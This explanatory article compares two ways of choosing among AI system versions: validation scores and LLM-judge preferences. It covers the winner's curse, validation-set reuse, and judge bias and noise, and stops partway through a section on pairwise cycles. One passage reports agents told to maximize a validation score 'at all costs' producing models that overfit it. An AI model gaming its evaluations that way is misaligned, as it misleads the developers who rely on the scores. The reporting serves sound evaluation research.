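# Choosing among AI systems by validation score or by an LLM judge's preference: how consistent and reliable each is

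## The choice and the two ways of making it

Developers often have several versions of an AI system and can keep only one. These versions, called candidate systems or candidates, may differ in their model, checkpoint (a copy of a model saved at some point in its training), prompts or harness. A harness is the prompts, tools, skills and code around a fixed model that turn it into an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. There are two common ways to choose among candidates automatically. One is to run them on tasks with known answers and keep the one with the best validation score, which is its average result on those tasks. The other is to show their outputs to a language model, called an LLM judge, and keep the candidate whose outputs it prefers.

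### Who has to choose

A team that trains a model has to decide which checkpoint to release. A team that builds on someone else's model has to pick a prompt, often early on. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies using language models to classify text need a reasonably good prompt before they can launch, when they don't yet have large labelled datasets. Teams face the choice again whenever a stronger model appears. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, teams without automated evaluations then face weeks of testing, while teams that have them can upgrade in days.

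In some newer systems, no person makes the choice. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes new harness code for a fixed model, reads the code, scores and logs of every earlier attempt, and tries again. A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. Nobody reads that many closely, so the selection rule largely determines the final system. The choice can have a large effect on performance. Lee and colleagues cite a sixfold gap on one benchmark from changing only the harness.

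### Choosing by validation score

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes the simplest form of this loop. The loop starts with the version now in use (the incumbent) and a set of tasks with known answers or tests (the validation set).

1. A person or a model proposes a few candidates. In most of Hu and Tang's own runs a model reads the current instruction, a description of the task and four examples of failure, then writes four new instructions.
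2. Each candidate attempts the same tasks as the incumbent, and a check marks every result 1 for right or 0 for wrong.
3. On each task the loop subtracts the incumbent's mark from the candidate's. The average of these differences is the candidate's measured gain.
4. The candidate with the largest gain replaces the incumbent, provided the gain is above zero. Then the loop starts again, usually on the same tasks.

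Both systems attempt the same tasks, so neither can score higher by being given easier ones. The difference between their scores comes only from discordant tasks, which one system gets right and the other gets wrong.

Developers compare candidates on a set of tasks called the selection set. The winner's score on this set tends to overstate how good it is, because it may have won partly through luck on those particular tasks. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Careful developers therefore hold back a test set that plays no part in the choice. Lee and colleagues never show test results to their coding agent, and they use the test set only after the search ends.

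A validation score is attractive because it rests on something outside any model's opinion, such as whether code runs. Anthropic lists speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility among the strengths of checks written in code. The developer has to supply labels, but need not start with many. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large, obvious effects. It adds that mature agents may need larger and harder sets to detect smaller effects.

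### Choosing by a judge's preference

Labels are often missing or unsuitable. Human annotation is slow and expensive, as You, Cai and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, and automatic metrics work only where someone can state the target formally. *Evolving Agents in the Dark* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that even a developer who can afford labels may struggle to collect tasks that resemble the ones the agent will face next. An agent in daily use, however, leaves a long record of real tasks, all unlabelled.

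Pan and colleagues' method, Retrospective Harness Optimization, uses that record. A model rates past tasks for difficulty, and an algorithm picks ten that are hard and varied. The agent attempts each one three more times with its existing harness. The model reads these attempts, notes where they failed or contradicted each other, and writes three candidate harnesses in response. The agent then attempts the same ten tasks with each candidate.

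For each task, the model compares the candidate's run with one fixed run of the old harness and returns a whole number from −10 (a severe regression) to +10 (a change from unacceptable to excellent). The candidate with the highest average over the ten tasks replaces the old harness only if that average is above zero. No one supplies correct answers, and the same underlying model solves the tasks, rewrites the harness and judges the outcome. Pan and colleagues call the preference a noisy estimator and require an average strictly above zero because accepting ties would risk regressions for no expected gain.

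This is pairwise judging, in which the judge sees two outputs side by side. In pointwise judging, the judge scores each output alone, say from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues prefer pairs because, they say, a lone score depends on how the judge calibrates its scale. They compare candidate prompts with each other instead of with an incumbent, and compute win rates, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one prompt's output to another's. Unlike validation scores, win rates can form a cycle in which the first prompt beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, so no prompt beats all the others. When that happens, Wu and colleagues keep the prompt that beats the most others.

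Wu and colleagues shuffle the order in which the judge sees the two outputs. Pan and colleagues always show the candidate's run first, because their judge tended to favour the later option in pilot runs. If this bias is the same for every candidate, it would not change which of the three ranks first, but it could push a candidate's score above zero or keep it below.

Another reason to use a judge, besides missing labels, is that a pass mark leaves a lot out. The best measure of how much is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 code changes written by AI agents. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that grades each fix by running the project's tests. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half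 of the changes that pass, for reasons that include poor code quality, breaking other code and failing to fix the issue. The estimate adjusts for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

The shortfall differed between models, which matters when choosing among them. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the sample, and a pass rate would not show that. The study establishes that differences beyond the pass rate are worth examining, but METR's reviewers were people who knew the code, so it does not establish that an LLM judge would detect them.

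A judge can also miss what a simple check would catch. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight. Checking the database would show whether the reservation exists, but a judge that reads only the conversation can't tell. You et al. describe the same gap for files, running programs and live web pages. They survey judges that gather such evidence themselves, whereas an ordinary LLM judge has to decide from what it is given.

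### When a model grades against an answer key

Many tasks have a known answer but no simple way to check for it. If the reference answer is "Vienna" and the candidate writes "the Austrian capital", a program that compares strings marks it wrong. Developers often give a language model the question, the reference answer and the candidate's answer, and have it judge whether the two answers agree.

When an LLM grades each output against a fixed answer, the result is a validation score from an imperfect grader. It is not a preference, because the LLM does not compare candidates. Wu and colleagues use both procedures in one study. On questions from MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset, their judge chooses prompts by comparing outputs without the reference answers. A model then scores the chosen prompts' outputs from 1 to 5 against those answers to measure how good the prompts are.

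*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compares an LLM's grading with that of two people, who checked 400 short answers against the references without seeing the LLM's marks. It measures agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. Kappa was 0.97 between the LLM and one annotator, 0.93 between the LLM and the other, and 0.95 between the two annotators. On that evidence, the LLM grades as well as a person.

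Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) report a less encouraging result in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. Across 624 answers, an LLM grading against references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. The two findings are compatible because the human graders had different tasks. In the first study, they checked answers against the key, so any error in the key also affected their grades. Feng and colleagues' annotators judged whether the answers were factually correct. A model can therefore apply an answer key about as well as a person does and still misgrade answers because the key is incomplete.

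Such errors do the most damage when they affect one candidate more than the other. A grader that is equally strict with both mostly lowers both scores, but one that rejects a phrasing only one candidate uses can change the winner. Feng and colleagues found a reversal of this kind, though the grader was exact string matching, not an LLM. They compared rules for stating how confident a model is in its answers, scoring each rule by the mean squared gap between stated confidence and correctness. On 141 answers, the selected rules scored 0.239 better than the model's raw confidence under string matching, but 0.103 worse under human labels. On fresh questions, the rules again scored worse under human labels, but the gap was much smaller and its confidence interval included zero. All the LLM graders they tried made the choice that human labels favoured on the pooled answers, although not within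 every subgroup.

Checks written in code also have this weakness. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. The grading had rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

### A running example

Suppose that the truth about two candidates, A and B, looks like this over all the tasks they will ever meet:

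| Share of tasks | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | right | wrong |
| 10% | wrong | right |
| 75% | same result as B | same result as A |

A is truly 5 percentage points better, so the developer should keep it, but they don't know this and see only a sample of tasks. A quarter of all tasks are discordant, meaning one system succeeds and the other fails, and only these affect which system has the higher validation score. A judge can also state a preference on the other three quarters. Wu and colleagues' judge for multiple-choice questions does this by comparing the quality of the reasoning when two prompts lead to the same answer.

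Two kinds of error, noise and bias, can lead the developer to choose B. Noise averages out as the number of tasks grows. A small validation set may happen to contain more of the tasks that favour B, and a larger one is less likely to. Bias shifts the result in the same direction however many tasks there are. Feng and colleagues make this distinction for graders whose marks change from run to run. Averaging several runs reduces the fluctuation but not the systematic error.

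Consistency is how often a method makes the same choice when someone repeats it. Reliability is how often, or how closely, its choice matches the candidate that is actually best. Selection regret is the test performance lost by keeping the chosen candidate instead of the best one available. Keeping B gives a regret of 5 points, and keeping A gives zero. Regret is useful because a count of wrong choices treats small and large losses alike.

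A method can be fully consistent and wrong. If a judge always prefers the longer answer and B writes more on every task, B will win every comparison, and will win them all again the next day or on a thousand new tasks. The judge is then perfectly consistent but has zero reliability. Each repetition loses the same 5 points, and adding tasks only makes the wrong choice look more certain.

Real judges can come close to this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges for, among other things, position bias, which is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so a fair judge should pick each position about half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, missed that even split by 19 points, the most of any judge. It also had the highest agreement with itself when they repeated the test, at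 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper calls this self-agreement "reliability", as psychometricians do, and uses "validity" for measuring the right thing, so in the terms above Qwen 3 8B was highly consistent but strongly biased.

A good judge must be sensitive to changes in quality as well as consistent. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes that a verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality, and change when a small edit does. Judges that did well on the first condition, with an average score of 0.945, scored 0.319 on the second.

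Validation scores can be falsely reassuring in the same way. If a developer reruns the same tests on the candidates' saved outputs, the same candidate will win every time, but this doesn't show which would win on other tasks. A claim of consistency therefore depends on what the developer repeated. Regrading the same outputs is the easiest check to pass. Rerunning the candidates is a harder one, because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and drawing new tasks is harder still.

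## Theory: how noise distorts a choice by validation score

A little algebra shows how often chance in the selection of validation tasks leads to choosing the wrong system, at least when nobody has used the validation set before.

### Comparing two candidates

The measured difference between A and B is the average over tasks of a score that is +1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B succeeds, and 0 if both succeed or both fail.

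Write q for the discordance rate (the share of discordant tasks) and Δ for the true difference. The square of a task's result is 1 on a discordant task and 0 on any other, so its mean is q. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, which here is q − Δ². Averaging over n independent tasks divides this by n, which gives the formula that Hu and Tang use:

variance of the measured difference = (q − Δ²) / n

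In the running example q is 0.25 and Δ is 0.05, so the variance is 0.2475/n. With 50 tasks the standard error (the square root of the variance) is about 7 points, more than the 5-point difference the developer hopes to detect. If the errors are normally distributed, A wins about 76% of the time. With 400 tasks the standard error is about 2.5 points and A wins about 98% of the time.

The 76% figure counts half of the ties as wins for A. With 50 tasks, A leads in about 71% of samples, B leads in about 20%, and the rest are ties. A loop that keeps the incumbent on a tie would therefore replace B with A only about 71% of the time.

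Small differences take many tasks to detect because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks. A developer who wants to choose A 95% of the time needs about 270 tasks. If A were only 2.5 points better, with the same discordance rate, they would need about 1,080.

How often the two systems disagree matters as well as sample size. If A were 5 points better but the two disagreed on only 10% of tasks, a 50-task comparison would favour A about 87% of the time. So a small edit that changes few answers is easier to assess than a rewrite that changes many for the same net gain. Randomness in the systems themselves adds disagreement. Two identical copies of an agent that has a 50% chance of solving each task will disagree on half the tasks, although neither is better. Averaging several runs per task reduces this noise, but not the noise from which tasks happen to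 be in the set.

The formula also shows why both candidates should attempt the same tasks. If A is truly right on 60% of tasks and B on 55%, and each has its own 50 tasks, the variance of the difference is roughly double what it would be if they shared tasks, and A wins only 69% of the time. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use a paired test because competing systems tend to fail on the same items. They applied it to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition platform, comparing the top entry on the public leaderboard with the next nine on 8,400 items not used for that ranking. After they corrected for making nine comparisons, only two of the nine differed significantly from the top entry.

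### Choosing the best of several

With more candidates, luck has more chances to produce a high score. Hu and Tang model a round in which K candidates compete to replace an incumbent, and they split each candidate's measured gain into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + candidate-specific error

The true gains vary around their average with standard deviation s. The shared error comes from the incumbent's score. If that score was too high by chance on these tasks, every candidate's gain looks smaller by the same amount. The candidate-specific error, with variance e², comes from chance in the candidate's own score. Hu and Tang assume that the true gains and the two errors are independent and normally distributed.

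The shared error can't change which candidate comes first, because it shifts all their scores by the same amount. It also cancels when one candidate's score is subtracted from another's, so the variance of the difference comes only from the two candidate-specific errors. Half of that variance equals e², and a developer can estimate it from the task-by-task results.

One more quantity is κ (kappa), the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. On average, the winner's measured gain exceeds that of the average candidate by κ√(s² + e²). This lead has a real part and an illusory part:

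real gain from choosing = κ × s² / √(s² + e²)

winner's curse = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

The real gain also equals s × κ × r, where r is the correlation between measured and true quality across the candidates. With perfect measurement, r is 1 and the gain is s × κ, and noise reduces the gain to a fraction r of that.

Take four candidates whose true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, and a candidate-specific error variance of 0.05/n. The formulas then give these averages:

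| Tasks | Correlation r | Winner's score overstates its quality by | Real gain over the average candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.47 | 5.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 64 | 0.73 | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 256 | 0.91 | 0.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,024 | 0.97 | 0.2 points | 3.0 points |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 3.1 points |

With 16 tasks, the winner appears to lead the average candidate by 6.5 points, but less than a quarter of that lead is real. Choosing on 16 tasks still achieves almost half the gain of a perfect choice. Choosing on 256 tasks achieves about nine tenths, and using 1,024 adds little.

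The last column compares the winner with the average candidate, not with the incumbent. If the average rewrite is 5 points worse than the incumbent, a winner that beats that average by 2.8 points is still 2.2 points worse than the incumbent.

The two formulas also imply that a choice can be good even when the winner's score is badly overstated. A developer limited to 256 candidate runs could test four candidates on 64 tasks each, which would yield a real gain of 2.3 points and overstate the winner's score by 2.0. Testing sixteen candidates on 16 tasks each would yield a slightly larger gain, 2.5 points, but overstate the winner's score by 8.7. This comparison assumes that the extra candidates are as good on average as the first four, and it ignores the time and money needed to write them.

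Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse, a name from a 2006 article. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives corrected results for that article's simulation, which has three alternatives with evenly spaced true values and estimates whose errors have standard deviation 1. When the true values are equal, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With a spacing of 1, the average excess is 0.54 and the best alternative wins 73% of the time. With a spacing of 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a spacing of 1, so the excess shrinks more slowly with spacing than the article reported. The excess is largest when the alternatives are equally good, in which case choosing any of them gives the same true value.

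*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes how far the winning estimate lies above the winner's true value from how far it lies above the best true value available. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives the selection regret.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured both the regret and the excess over the truly best value. They recorded the answers of one small language model under eight configurations, which differed in temperature, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. They then repeatedly drew 64 tasks from these records, scored either all eight configurations on the same 64 or each on its own 8, and picked the highest scorer.

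On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the winning score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.1 points with shared tasks and 18.9 with separate ones. Regret was 0.4 points with shared tasks and 2.5 with separate ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, separate tasks raised the excess from 1.1 to 6.9 points but left regret almost unchanged, at 0.45 points against 0.48. Sharing takes eight times as many runs, so the comparison is most useful to developers with few labels and spare computing time.

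Viakhirev and colleagues also proved that, for four equally good candidates with independent errors of equal variance, the constant κ is at most about 1.22 whatever the error distribution, compared with 1.03 for normal errors. A developer with few candidates can therefore use the normal figure as a fair guide.

Machine learning researchers encountered this problem when tuning their models' settings. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) argues that when a score is used to choose between candidates, low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias. A score that is 10 points too low for every candidate still ranks the best one first, but a score that is right on average and fluctuates widely will often rank a worse one first. In the paper's simulation, settings chosen with 256 validation examples clustered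 more tightly around the best settings than those chosen with 64, and there were fewer bad outcomes.

They also show that more freedom to tune can make the result worse. On 13 benchmarks, they compared a simple classifier with a flexible version that had a separate setting for every input feature. The flexible version could imitate the simple one exactly, so with a perfect selection score it should never have done worse. But the simple version had significantly lower test error on most benchmarks, and the flexible version on only one. On a heart-disease dataset, the flexible version had a better selection score but made errors on 22.8% of test cases, against 16.7% for the simple one. Prompts and harnesses offer even more freedom, since a model can rewrite them freely.

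### Accepting the winner

Accepting the best candidate whenever its measured gain is above zero adds to the winner's curse when most proposals are harmful. Hu and Tang consider a single candidate that makes the system worse by one standard error. Noise makes it look like an improvement 16% of the time, and then its measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. If the standard error is 7 points, a developer who accepts the candidate will have measured a gain of nearly 4 points on average for a change that actually loses 7.

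Repeating this can make a system worse while its log shows steady progress. Suppose all four candidates in every round are truly 2 points worse than the incumbent, and the shared and candidate-specific errors each have variance 0.05/n. With 16 new tasks each round, the loop accepts one of them in about 70% of rounds and loses 1.4 points per round on average. With 256 new tasks it still accepts one in about 37% of rounds. Testing more candidates per round makes this worse, because one of them is more likely to be lucky. (The normal approximation is rough at 16 tasks, where a score can move only in steps of about 6 points.)

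A stricter threshold would help in theory. Hu and Tang show that, when there is no shared error, the best threshold for a single round is the average harm of a proposal multiplied by e²/s². If proposals lose 2 points on average and s is 3 points, a candidate should lead by at least 6.9 points on 16 tasks but only 0.4 points on 256. This threshold is optimal for only one round and assumes new tasks. In Hu and Tang's complete runs, which reused their tasks, the stricter rules they tried did no better overall than accepting any gain.

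### Reusing the validation set

The formulas so far assume that the candidates don't depend on the validation tasks. That holds in the first round. In later rounds, a model writes new candidates by editing the incumbent, which was selected because it did well on those tasks. The new candidates therefore depend on the validation set, so it is no longer a fresh sample for them.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a statistical guarantee applies to a hypothesis that the analyst chose before seeing the data. In an adaptive analysis, the hypothesis depends on earlier results from the same data, so the guarantee no longer applies, even if every step would be sound on new data.

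A simulation with pure noise shows how much a validation score can overstate accuracy. It used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 validation examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, which scored over 63% on both sets. The validation score was inflated because the analyst had also used the validation set to select the attributes, so the classifier combined 500 small correlations that had arisen by chance.

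Research on adaptive data analysis studies what can still be guaranteed when a developer reuses the same data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) showed that an analyst can accurately estimate a number of averages that grows exponentially with the sample size, even when the choice of each average depends on earlier estimates. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later reduced the sample size that such guarantees require. The guarantees depend on limiting what each estimate reveals about the data, usually by adding noise, so they don't cover a developer who sees exact scores and keeps reusing the same data.

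The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues turns this into a practical method, Thresholdout. It compares a candidate's averages on the training and validation data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the validation set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the validation average with noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the method stops returning results. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

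The proven guarantee is of limited use for choosing among AI systems. With the theorem's constants, answering 100 questions to within 5 points at 95% confidence would take more than five million validation examples, even with the smallest budget. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's values are not meant for direct use, and they chose looser ones for their experiment. The theory does establish that the damage from reusing a validation set depends on how much information leaks from it, not simply on how many times someone consults it.

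Blum and Hardt apply this idea to leaderboards. They describe a simple way to exploit an ordinary leaderboard, which returns a precise score for every submission. A contestant submits k sets of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and submits their majority vote. On a leaderboard with n labels, the vote's score beats chance by an amount that grows with √(k/n), but its accuracy on new data is no better than chance.

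Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, reveals a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With k submissions scored on n examples, its error is at most on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n, whatever strategy the contestants use. Because k appears only inside a logarithm, thousands of submissions do little more harm than hundreds. They suggest that this may explain why reusing the same examples often does little harm in practice, since an analyst who only checks whether each new version is well above the previous best is in effect using the Ladder.

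Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) give a version with usable numbers in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. An AI agent submits models and learns only whether each one improved on the best so far. For 50 submissions with seven improvements (counting the first model as one), there are about 14 million possible sequences of feedback. The agent's final model depends on the validation set only through this feedback, so the guarantee has to cover about 14 million possible models.

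With 5,000 validation examples, this puts the true accuracy within 4.7 points of the measured one, with 95% confidence for all seven improvements at once. A similar calculation for 50 models fixed in advance gives 2.8 points, so adaptive search widens the margin by less than a factor of two. With only 256 examples, the 4.7-point margin grows to about 21 points, which is too wide to help most developers.

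The bound also requires that the agent receives no other information about the validation tasks. Many loops that improve prompts or harnesses break this condition because the model that writes the next candidate reads scores, failed answers or whole logs from the tasks used for selection, and a single log can reveal far more than one bit.

Bertran and colleagues think that ordinary research overfits little because successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. They had a second agent rebuild the first agent's models from the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens (word fragments), without access to the validation set. The rebuilt models largely matched the originals' performance. When they gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models did over 10% better on validation than on held-out data, and this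 advantage disappeared in the rebuilt versions. These results are encouraging for validation sets as large as theirs, which had at least 5,000 examples. They are weak evidence about loops that reuse 16 or 64 tasks, where luck on a few items can outweigh a real improvement.

### Lock-in

Reusing tasks also causes what Hu and Tang call lock-in. The error in a measured gain is the candidate's luck minus the incumbent's. The incumbent's luck averages zero on new tasks but above zero on reused ones, because good luck on those tasks helped it win. Every later candidate has to overcome that luck.

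In the worked example with 16 tasks, the first winner's score is about 5 points too high. If the next candidate is truly 3 points better and its own score is accurate, it will score about 2 points lower than the winner, and the loop will reject it. When noise in the candidate's score is included, it has about a 36% chance of replacing the winner, compared with about 65% if both were scored on 16 new tasks.

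These figures assume that the candidate's luck is independent of the incumbent's. A light edit of the incumbent will probably answer most tasks the same way and so share much of its luck, which makes the handicap smaller. A candidate that works quite differently faces the full handicap. Lock-in can therefore favour small edits over new approaches, even when a new approach is better. Hu and Tang present lock-in as a possible mechanism; they found patterns consistent with it in their runs but did not isolate it as the cause.

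Lock-in also protects the system against harmful changes. Blum and Hardt use a similar argument to explain why the Ladder resists their attack. Each lucky submission raises the score that the next random one must beat, so false improvements become rare. In the earlier example, where all four candidates were 2 points worse than the incumbent, a 5-point handicap cuts the chance of accepting one from about 70% to about 35%. A developer who draws new tasks every round removes the obstacle to real improvements but also loses this protection. Larger validation sets reduce both the incumbent's luck and the candidates' luck.

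## Theory: what a judge's preference can and cannot reveal

Using more tasks reduces the noise in a judge's preference but not its bias. A simple model shows how noise and bias combine. Its numbers are illustrative, except those measured in a named paper.

### Two candidates

Let a be the share of tasks that only A gets right (15% in the running example) and b the share that only B gets right (10%). On these discordant tasks, the judge picks the right answer with probability q. On the other 75%, the tied tasks, neither result is better, so the judge decides on something else, such as style. Let t be the margin by which it favours A on tied tasks. If it picks A on 47.5% of them and B on 52.5%, t is −5 points.

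A's lead is the share of all tasks on which the judge prefers A, minus the share on which it prefers B:

A's expected lead = (a − b)(2q − 1) + (1 − a − b)t

The factor 2q − 1 appears because each wrong verdict cancels a right one. With q at 0.85 and no lean, A leads by 3.5 points instead of the true 5. A lean of 5 points towards B acts on three quarters of the tasks, so it subtracts 3.75 points and puts B ahead by a quarter of a point. A small lean can outweigh a real difference in accuracy because it affects so many tasks.

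The table gives the chance of choosing A, assuming normally distributed errors and a judge that must always pick a side.

| Tasks | Validation score | Judge, no lean | Judge, 5-point lean to B | Judge, 10-point lean to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76% | 60% | 49% | 39% |
| 400 | 98% | 76% | 48% | 21% |
| 3,300 | nearly 100% | 98% | 44% | 1% |

With the 5-point lean, the choice is close to a coin flip at any realistic number of tasks, and adding tasks only makes B more likely to be chosen. With the 10-point lean, adding tasks makes the wrong choice almost certain.

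Even in the column without a lean, the judge needs about 3,300 tasks to match 400 labelled ones. Its errors on discordant tasks roughly double the number required, and forced choices on tied tasks roughly quadruple it, because each forced choice adds a random vote that carries no information about accuracy. If the judge could declare a tie on exactly those tasks, about 820 tasks would be enough.

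Forced choices also cannot reveal how many tasks are really ties, as *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves. An even split could mean that two candidates are equivalent on every task, or that each is clearly better on half of them. However, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that letting judges declare ties increased both position bias and contradictory preferences in its tests, which used OpenAI models from 2023.

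The value of q depends heavily on the judge and the task. Wu and colleagues measured it on reasoning problems where two prompts had led to different answers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, chose the right answer 85% of the time on puzzles about who is lying, but only 59% of the time on geometry problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model of late 2025, was right 99% and 87% of the time, respectively. If q were 59%, A's lead in the running example would shrink to 0.9 points, and a lean of just over 1 point would reverse it.

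A judge that is more accurate on discordant tasks can lean further towards B on tied tasks without choosing B. But even a judge that never erred on discordant tasks would choose B if it leaned more than 6.7 points towards B on tied ones. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis that similarly found that a judge's bias can disturb a ranking even when its accuracy is high.

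The model assumes that the judge leans toward B only on tied tasks. This assumption favors the judge, because a taste for B's style would probably affect discordant tasks too. If the judge is right 80% of the time when A has the correct answer and 90% of the time when B does, A's lead falls from 3.5 points to 1, before counting any lean on tied tasks.

A lean can also help, because when two prompts reach the same answer, the one with sounder reasoning may well be the more accurate prompt overall. Wu and colleagues tested this by pairing a more accurate prompt with a less accurate one and looking only at problems that both had solved. On most sets of problems, the judge moderately preferred the more accurate prompt. A 5-point lean towards A would raise A's lead from 3.5 to 7.25 points, and about 765 forced choices would then match 400 labelled tasks.

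Since a developer can't tell in advance which way the lean goes, one compromise is to give verdicts on reasoning less weight. Wu and colleagues tried crediting 0.7 of a win to the preferred prompt and 0.3 to the other, instead of 1 and 0. Their search generally found better prompts sooner with this discount than with full weight. In the running example, the same discount would leave A 2 points ahead despite a 5-point lean towards B. The discount needs no labels, because a program can check whether two multiple-choice answers agree without knowing which is correct.

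Position bias is easier to remove, because a developer can show the same two outputs in both orders. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the average of the log-odds from the two orders reflects the judge's preference, and half their difference reflects the position bias. If a judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% when it comes second, its preference for A without position bias is about 71%. Swapping the order doesn't remove style bias, because each output keeps its style in either position.

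### Several candidates

With several candidates, what matters is how much the judge's bias differs between them, since a bias common to all leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose that

judge's score = λ × true quality + bias + noise

where λ is how many points the judge's score rises for each point of true quality. It equals 2q − 1 in the two-candidate model, or 0.7 when q is 0.85. Let s be the standard deviation of true quality across candidates and β that of the bias, and assume that the two are independent. With unlimited tasks the noise vanishes, and the correlation r between the judge's score and true quality reaches a ceiling:

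highest possible r = λs / √(λ²s² + β²)

With s at 3 points and β at 2, the ceiling is 0.72. In the earlier example of choosing by validation score, where each candidate's error variance was 0.05/n, about 61 labelled tasks gave the same correlation. Under these assumptions, then, unlimited judging is worth about 61 labelled tasks. The result changes sharply with the spread of the bias:

| Bias spread β | Ceiling on r | Labelled tasks with the same r | Real gain from choosing among four |
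|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.97 | 980 | 3.0 points |
| 1 point | 0.90 | 245 | 2.8 points |
| 2 points | 0.72 | 61 | 2.2 points |
| 3 points | 0.57 | 27 | 1.8 points |
| 4 points | 0.46 | 15 | 1.4 points |

The judge's preference is equivalent to 0.05λ²/β² labelled tasks, with β written as a fraction (0.02 for 2 points). Halving the bias spread, β, therefore quadruples the equivalent number of tasks. This number does not depend on the spread of true quality, s, because candidates that differ more are easier to rank by either method.

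Most of this value comes from the first few hundred judged tasks. If the judge's noise per task is as small as the validation score's, which would require the judge to declare ties sensibly, then 100 judged tasks are worth about 27 labelled ones and 400 are worth about 47. Judging more than 400 tasks adds the equivalent of at most 14 more labelled tasks.

Choosing the candidate with the highest judge score selects partly for bias, which creates a form of winner's curse that adding tasks doesn't remove. With β at 2 points and unlimited tasks, the highest-scoring of four candidates leads the average one by about 3 points on the judge's scale, and 1.4 of those points come from bias.

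The ceiling changes if the judge's bias is correlated with quality. If the judge prefers detailed answers and the better candidates give them, the bias helps the developer choose a better one. A correlation of 0.5 between bias and quality would raise the ceiling from 0.72 to 0.87, and a correlation of −0.5 would lower it to 0.54.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit by splitting the variance of a judged score into parts. The variance from the choice of tasks, randomness in the candidate's answers and leftover noise shrinks as the developer adds tasks, but the variance from the choice of judge shrinks only with more judges. In the paper's experiment, five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and then each judged all the answers. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Some of those leads were within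 the noise, but noise does not easily explain why Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first in its own judgment and came last by consensus.

Using several judges helps to the extent that their biases differ. If each of five judges has an independent bias with a spread of 2 points, their average is as informative as about 306 labelled tasks, five times as many as for one judge. If half of the bias variance is common to all five, that number falls to about 102. Zhu and colleagues rotate five judges across the questions so that the panel costs no more than a single judge. At five verdicts per question, the top model differed from the full panel's choice in 20% of resamples, compared with 51% for a single judge. But they measured success against the panel's own average, so a bias that all five judges share would not show up. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* found that judges did tend to disagree with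 human voters on the same comparisons.

### From pairwise verdicts to a winner

The cycles that win rates can form need not come from a confused judge. Suppose a judge ranks the outputs of three candidates, X, Y and Z, in one of three ways, each on a third of the tasks:

| Share of tasks | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | X | Y | Z |
| One third | Y | Z | X |
| One third | Z | X | Y |

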